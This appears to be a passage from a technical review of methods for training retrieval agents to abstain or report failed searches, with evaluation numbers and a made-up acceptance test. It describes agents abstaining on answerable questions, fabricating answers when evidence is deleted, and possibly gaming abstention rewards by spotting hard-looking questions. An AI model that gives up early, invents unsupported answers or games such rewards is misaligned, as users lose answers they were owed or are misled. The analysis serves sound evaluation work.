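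This measure counts every refusal as a success, so an agent that always refused would have a failure rate of zero. For the 3B model, the paper also reports the two parts separately, and KbPO averages 21.6% right answers and 14.1% refusals. *Search-R1*'s right answers and refusals total 27.8%. If it rarely refused, as in other tests, almost all of that total was right answers. KbPO would then have given about six fewer right answers and eight fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than *Search-R1*, a much worse trade-off than BAPO's.

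The reward for choosing the right strategy did help the agent answer questions. Without it, the overlap score on five of the sets fell from 28.1 to 20.8.

In one of the paper's examples, it is hard to verify that the agent had good reason to trust its memory. The question asked which of two films had the younger director, and the search returned pages about medical awards. The agent recognized that these were irrelevant and named the correct film. Feng and colleagues credit its internal knowledge, but a random guess between two films would be right half the time. The reply also didn't mention that no search result supported the answer.

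*KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026), by three of the same researchers, addresses a different problem with KbPO. The reward at the end reflects whether the agent chose the right strategy, but gives little guidance on the reasoning that leads to that choice. KbSD uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" copy is given a hint containing the memory and retrieval scores and the preferred strategy, and writes out its reasoning. The "student" copy learns to reason the same way without the hint. This training runs alongside KbPO's ordinary reinforcement learning.

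The student's training depends on the preferred strategy. Where it should abstain, it learns from the full range of the teacher's reasoning, because there are many good ways to explain that the evidence is insufficient. Where memory and search results are both reliable, the student writes its own reasoning, and training discourages reasoning the teacher would be unlikely to write, which narrows the student to the teacher's main approach. For the other two strategies, the method mixes both kinds of learning.

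The failure rate fell from KbPO's 57.99% to 41.18% with the 7B model, and from 64.32% to 47.60% with the 3B model. The paper doesn't report right answers and refusals separately, so the whole drop of about 17 points in each case could come from extra refusals, including refusals of questions that KbPO had answered correctly.

Most of the gain came from copying the teacher's full range of reasoning. On five question sets with the 3B model, the failure rate was 61.9% without a teacher, 49.1% when the student copied that full range for every strategy, and 46.5% with the full method. With only the narrowing method, the failure rate was 64.3%, slightly worse than with no teacher.

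Because the teacher also sees the reference answer, it could write reasoning that appears to find the answer in search results that don't contain it, and the student could learn to do the same. Anyone using this method should check the teacher's reasoning against the retrieved text before training on it.

### What each method treats as the limit of ability

Each method defines "too hard" differently, so whether an agent should abstain on a given question can depend on the method.

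| Method | When abstaining earns a reward | When the method estimates this |
|---|---|---|
| BAPO | No attempt in the group is right | Throughout training |
| AWA-RL | Always, but more when the model's success rate is low | Once before training, with a correction for each batch |
| KbPO and KbSD | The model usually fails without search, and a judge finds the results unhelpful | Memory once before training, search results during training |

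An estimate made before training can become outdated. Tang and colleagues make this argument about when an agent should search, since an agent that improves can answer from memory some questions it used to look up and needs fewer searches for others. The same applies to abstention. If an agent had a 10% chance on a question before training and has a 60% chance now, AWA-RL's base reward still treats it as a question to avoid. The batch correction adjusts the overall abstention rate, but its target also comes from the old estimates.

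BAPO avoids this problem by using the current attempts, but eight attempts give a noisy estimate. If the model is right one time in eight, BAPO will reward abstention on the question in some rounds of training and discourage it in others. Extra attempts reduce the noise but take more computing time, and BAPO makes them only when the first eight contain neither a right answer nor an abstention.

The two methods also train on different questions. BAPO would reward an abstention on questions that the model always fails, but Zhang and colleagues filter these out, so AWA-RL has to teach the agent to abstain using questions that it sometimes gets right.

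### A hard question is not a failed search

All of these methods share a weakness, although KbPO and KbSD partly avoid it. They reward abstention because the model failed in training, and a model can fail even if the evidence is in its search results. It can also succeed when the evidence is missing. The search for Cheltenham's river could go wrong in both ways:

- The index contains an article on the Chelt and the agent retrieves it, but misreads it in all eight attempts. BAPO rewards "I don't know". That reply is true, but "the sources don't name the river" would be false, and BAPO doesn't check the reason.
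- The index contains nothing about the river, but one attempt in eight recalls the Chelt from memory. BAPO then discourages the attempts that honestly reported finding nothing.

An agent could earn these rewards by learning what hard questions look like. It might abstain because a question contains a long chain of clues or an obscure name, without reading the search results closely. It would do well on the usual test sets, where hard questions are often the ones it gets wrong. But it could still invent an answer to an easy-looking question when a company's document store has nothing on the subject.

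Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward tied to the model's ability may make it refuse more often on topics it knows poorly, such as minority cultures. If the agent has learned to abstain on obscure topics in general, people who ask about them would get more refusals than other users, even when the source contains a good answer.

One of BAPO's examples gives some evidence that the agents do read their results. The question was where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born. An agent trained with ordinary GRPO saw no page about the film, but picked a director from the results and gave his birthplace. The BAPO agent noted that it had found only other films set in the Pampas, and replied "I don't know".

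All attempts at a question might also fail because the reference answer is faulty. In that example, the reference answer is "Italian", which isn't a place of birth. If a training question had such a label, BAPO could reward abstention even if the agent could find the birthplace.

An example from AWA-RL comes even closer to a report of a failed search. The agent had to find how many miles of highway are in a city where a Chinese emperor once greeted a visitor. It identified the city as Nanjing and found its highway density but not the total length. Its reply stated all this and concluded that it did not have enough information. The prompt asked for a rationale and citations, but the reward for abstaining doesn't depend on whether the rationale is accurate.

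AWA-RL's agent also abstained more on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on the harder MuSiQue, which suggests that it had not simply learned to avoid hard questions. However, a model trained only on demonstrations, 10% of which were refusals, showed the same pattern, abstaining on 22.8% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 5.8% of MuSiQue questions. Missing evidence may be easier to notice in 2WikiMultiHopQA, regardless of the reward.

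A direct test would compare each agent's abstentions on the same questions with the evidence present and with it deleted, but none of the papers on BAPO, AWA-RL, KbPO and KbSD reports this comparison. *EchoSpec* reports such a test, in which search agents abstained only slightly more often when the evidence was deleted.

*EchoSpec* gives the full reward of 1 for abstaining only when the researchers have deleted the passage that supports the answer. It gives a smaller reward for a right answer if the agent never retrieved that passage, which discourages answering from memory or from a copied claim. The agent also gets a small bonus for retrieving useful passages, whether it then answers or abstains.

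A builder could combine the two approaches by adding questions with deleted evidence to BAPO's training. On those questions, the bonus for abstaining should apply even if the agent guesses the answer in one of its attempts, because the builder knows that the search results can't support that answer. On questions with the evidence intact, BAPO's usual rule would still discourage the agent from abstaining when it can answer.

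It is also unclear how well these methods would work for current search agents. All were tested on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the noise and constant change of the web. Most of the questions were multi-step, and BAPO's agents could search only three times. If each attempt took 50 searches instead, the 24 attempts that BAPO sometimes makes would require 1,200 searches for one training question.

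Larger models also remember more, which makes the shared weakness worse. If a model often answers correctly from memory when the evidence is missing, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, many groups of eight attempts would contain a right answer. BAPO would then discourage the attempts in those groups that truthfully reported a failed search.

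## Checking that the agent does not give up too early

An agent that has learned to report failed searches may start abstaining on questions that one more search would have answered. In one example from *SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the agent had to find mutations in the RNLS gene that are linked to cerebral amyloid deposition at a strict level of statistical significance. It ran a reasonable keyword search, saw no direct match on the first page of results, and concluded that no such evidence existed. It could instead have looked up the condition in a catalogue of genetic studies and then checked for the gene.

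The user sees only the abstention, which looks the same whether or not it is justified. To find out how often the agent gives up too early, a builder has to make it keep searching after it abstains.

### Making the agent continue

The test needs questions whose answers the builder knows:

1. Collect the runs in which the agent abstained.
2. Check whether the retrieved text already contained the answer. If it did, the agent needed to read better, not search more.
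3. Restart the other runs from the point where the agent stopped, and require a fixed number of further searches. Another option is to give the questions to a comparable agent with a larger budget.
4. Count how many runs now end in a right answer that the results support, how many in a wrong answer, and how many in another abstention.
5. Repeat the test on questions whose evidence has been deleted, where the search results cannot support any new answer.

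The second step matters because an agent can miss evidence that it already has. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) put the decisive passages directly into the agents' context. In 19 of 51 runs, the agent still searched until it reached its limit of 20 rounds. But compared with unaided search, the passages raised accuracy by 26 percentage points for one model and 57 for the other. Supplying the missing passage is therefore a good way to check whether an abstention was due to missing evidence.

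Suppose the agent abstained on 100 questions, and ten more searches on each produce 30 supported right answers. The agent stopped too early to find those 30, but stopping may still have been the better choice. With the earlier penalty of 0.05 per search, the extra 1,000 searches subtract 50 from the score, while the 30 right answers add only 30. Continuing would be even less worthwhile if it also produced 20 wrong answers. The test also doesn't show that the other 70 questions have no answer in the source, because an eleventh search might find one.

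How much an agent gains by continuing to search depends partly on how early it stopped. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that their plain agent often stopped because it thought it had a sufficient answer or was stuck. When it proposed an answer, they told it that it had budget left and should explore other sources. Accuracy rose at first and then leveled off. They also built a system that checks each proposed answer against the conditions in the question. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system answered 18.7% of BrowseComp questions correctly when it stopped at the first answer that passed the check, and 24.6% when it used the remaining budget for new attempts.

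The longer an agent has already searched, the less it is likely to gain by continuing. In the six agents that Liu, Mao and colleagues studied, wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as right ones, but the last new evidence arrived only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later than in right runs. The researchers estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86% to 92% of each agent's right answers, and a limit of 40 at least 97%. This assumes that an agent would give the same answer if the limit stopped it after it had found a sufficient document. On questions like these, an agent that abstains after two searches may have given up too early, but abstaining after 40 is probably reasonable.

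### How HALT decides when to stop

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) proposes a stopping rule based on the evidence found so far. It starts with a list of claims the search has to support, one for each reasoning step. After each search, a small language model compares every new sentence with every claim and labels the pair as a match, a partial match or no match. HALT keeps the best label for each claim and stops searching once every claim has a match.

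For the question about Holst's river, the claims might be that a particular person composed *The Planets*, that he was born in a particular town, and that a particular river runs through that town. A page about Holst could match the first two. The agent would keep searching until it found a sentence that named the river.

The "gold" claims came from the datasets' own annotations, which a deployed agent would not have. The "generated" claims came from Qwen2.5-3B, which was given only the question. The labelling model was another copy of Qwen2.5-3B, trained on 9,626 examples from HotpotQA.

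The HALT evaluation used up to 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Each question had its own small collection of paragraphs, which always included the evidence. The agent, also based on Qwen2.5-3B, could make up to eight searches. A separate model then extracted an answer from everything retrieved. The score was exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference apart from minor formatting.

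| Dataset | Change in searches, gold claims | Change in exact match, gold claims (points) | Change in searches, generated claims | Change in exact match, generated claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | −37% | +1.5 | −17% | +0.3 |
| HotpotQA | −45% | −0.9 | −18% | −0.1 |
| MuSiQue | −20% | +0.3 | −2% | −0.1 |

The savings were large partly because the agent wasted so many searches, using its whole budget on 78% to 88% of questions. With generated claims, stopping every search after three rounds worked nearly as well as HALT. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, this limit gave an exact match of 18.4%, compared with 18.5% for HALT, which averaged 4.56 rounds. On the other two datasets, it scored about a point lower than HALT.

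HALT also adds computation, because the labelling model has to read every new sentence. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the average time still fell from 47.4 seconds to 40.6 with generated claims and 30.9 with gold claims, but HALT processed about 5,000 to 8,500 more tokens per question than it saved.

### When the agent stopped too soon

A larger agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, had the opposite problem of stopping too early. It nearly always stopped by itself, but by HALT's standard its evidence was incomplete on 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions. Roh and Han made it continue on these questions until HALT found a match for every gold claim or the agent had searched eight times.

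| Dataset | Questions continued | Questions that reached complete evidence | Gain in exact match if complete (points) | Gain if still incomplete (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 511 | 290 | 26.2 | 2.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 635 | 311 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| MuSiQue | 723 | 135 | 15.6 | 3.1 |

On the HotpotQA questions, exact match doubled from 0.162 to 0.323, or from about 83 right answers to 165. Always using all eight searches gave 0.311, or six fewer right answers, so most of the gain came from searching more rather than from stopping at the right point.

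Roh and Han argue that complete evidence explains the gain, because the improvement was concentrated in questions where the agent found complete evidence. But the agent is more likely both to find complete evidence and to answer correctly when a question is easy, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the evidence from that of question difficulty. With generated claims, the agent found complete evidence for only 114 of the same 511 questions, yet exact match over all 1,000 HotpotQA questions still rose by 7.1 points, compared with 8.2 with gold claims.

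The agent had stopped to answer, and some of its answers were already right, so the 51%, 64% and 79% are not rates of premature abstention. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) similarly notes of its own stopping test that an agent that stops before finding all the annotated evidence may still have enough to answer. Across all questions, continuing with gold claims added 8.2 right answers per 100 on HotpotQA, 2.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4.3 on MuSiQue. These gains are a better guide to how many right answers the agent loses by stopping early, though only for collections that contain the evidence.

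### Why HALT cannot tell that an answer is missing

HALT has a condition for a successful search but not for a failed one. If the index contains nothing about Cheltenham's river, the third claim never gets a match, and HALT lets the search continue until the agent stops or the budget runs out. The same would happen if the index contained the article but the queries were poor, the claim was badly written, or the labelling model missed the right sentence.

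In the MuSiQue results, a builder who took unmatched claims as proof that the evidence was absent would have been wrong every time. The collection contained the evidence for all 723 questions, but only 135 reached complete evidence with gold claims, and only 14 did with generated ones.

A full set of matches is more informative, but it can also be wrong. When Roh and Han replaced each question's claims with those of another question, HALT should almost never have stopped the search, but it stopped on 3.4% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 19.6% of HotpotQA questions.

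HALT was also tested with the smaller agent on an open corpus, all of Wikipedia as of 2018. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, the agent's exact match was 0.109, down from 0.306 with the small collections. With gold claims, HALT stopped only 6.4% of searches, down from 67.6%, and the number of searches fell by 4%.

Roh and Han describe HALT as abstaining on the remaining questions. It abstained only from stopping the search, and the agent went on to answer as usual. Their percentages imply these results:

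| | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALT found complete evidence | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| HALT did not | 936 | 86 | 850 |

A builder could make the agent abstain whenever HALT finds the evidence incomplete. In this test, that rule would remove 850 wrong answers and 86 of the 111 right ones. It would suit a user who needs to avoid errors, but an abstention would not mean that Wikipedia lacked the answer. Even with complete evidence, most answers were wrong by exact match. In another test, which used generated claims on 125 questions from Bamboogle, HALT stopped three searches, one of which gave a right answer.

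HALT's labels could still improve a report of a failed search. If the birthplace has a match but the river doesn't, the agent can report which step lacks support.

### BAPO's refusals compared with another agent's failures

Liu, Yin and colleagues checked whether their BAPO agent gave up too early by comparing it with an agent trained only for correct answers. They took the questions on which the BAPO agent replied "I don't know" and measured the share that the other agent also failed. They call this share the rejection success rate. It was 74.7% for the 3B model and 76.7% for both the 7B and 14B models.

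Even random refusals would sometimes fall on questions that the other agent fails, so these rates should be compared with how often that agent fails overall. In the main tests, the correctness-trained agents got about 55% of questions wrong at 3B, 49% at 7B and 43% at 14B. The BAPO agents clearly chose when to refuse better than chance, and their advantage over that baseline grew with model size, even though the rates themselves stayed nearly constant.

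The check used the best of five attempts, but a model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly fails all five 59% of the time. Some refusals that the check counts as correct may therefore be premature. Liu and colleagues' own analysis suggests that five attempts are too few. The share of questions with at least one right answer kept rising up to about 32 attempts, and they argue that 24 to 32 attempts give an accurate estimate of what the model can do.

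The scoring can also be too harsh. If the comparison agent is right once in five attempts, a refusal counts as a mistake. But users get only one attempt, and with a 20% chance of being right, abstaining is often the better choice. If a question counts as refused only when the agent abstains all five times, the rate leaves out questions on which it abstains occasionally, where premature abstentions may be most common.

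The comparison is also limited because it uses only one other model, which had the same training questions, search tool and maximum of three searches as the BAPO agent. When both fail, a fourth search or a stronger agent might still find the answer. A builder could make the BAPO agent run ten more searches on each question it refused, then have a stronger agent try any that remain unanswered.

### An acceptance test

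Before adopting a change that makes an agent abstain more often, a builder should measure how many more answerable questions the agent gives up on. In an invented example, a company has 100 questions about its private documents, which the model can't answer from memory. The agent gets each question twice, once with the evidence in the index and once with it deleted, and can make up to ten searches.

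The company is considering a stopping rule that removes the search tool after five useless results in a row. It is also considering further training with a fixed reward for abstaining.

| | Before | Stopping rule | Abstention reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence present** | | | |
| Right answers | 80 | 78 | 55 |
| Wrong answers | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| False abstentions | 6 | 12 | 40 |
| False abstentions that become right answers after ten more searches | 2 | 3 | 27 |
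| Searches per question | 5.0 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| **Evidence deleted** | | | |
| Justified abstentions | 25 | 70 | 85 |
| Fabrications | 75 | 30 | 15 |
| Searches per question | 9.0 | 6.5 | 2.4 |

The stopping rule looks promising. It prevents 45 fabrications and loses two right answers. It shortens searches only when the evidence is missing, which suggests that the agent is responding to what it finds. Few of the agent's false abstentions become right answers when it continues, so most come from questions that are hard for it anyway.

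The abstention reward prevents even more fabrications, but the company should probably reject it. The agent gives up after about two searches whether or not the evidence is there, and 27 of its 40 false abstentions disappear when it keeps searching. Judged on precision alone, the abstention reward would have looked better than the stopping rule, because 92% of the agent's answers are right when the evidence is present, compared with 89% under the stopping rule.

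The choice also depends on how often real searches fail. Suppose one question in ten has no answer in the company's documents, and a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Per 100 questions, right answers minus wrong ones would be 51.9 before the change, 58.2 with the stopping rule and 43.5 with the abstention reward. The reward would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. If half of the questions had no answer, as in the test, that threshold would be about 1.2 times.

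Counting searches in the score can also change the result. With the abstention reward, the agent makes about three fewer searches per question. Deducting 0.01 points per search would make that reduction worth about three points per 100 questions, much less than the 14.7-point difference in score. Deducting 0.05 would make it worth about 15 points, roughly equal to the difference.

Some precautions make the comparison more reliable:

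- Set the limits beforehand, for example that right answers may fall by at most three per 100.
- Start a new conversation for each question. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues found that earlier answerable questions made GPT-4o-mini less likely to abstain on a later unanswerable one.
- Count separately any false abstentions that follow a false "nothing found" message from the search tool, because the fault is then in the tool.

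A hundred pairs may be too few to detect a small loss. Suppose eight questions changed to a false abstention under the stopping rule and two changed the other way, giving the rise from six to 12. If the rule had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Roh and Han required their data to rule out a loss of more than two points in exact match. On HotpotQA with gold claims, 1,000 questions were not enough to do this, because the measured loss of 0.9 points had a margin of error reaching 2.6. The company could start using the stopping rule on a small share of real questions while testing it on a larger set.
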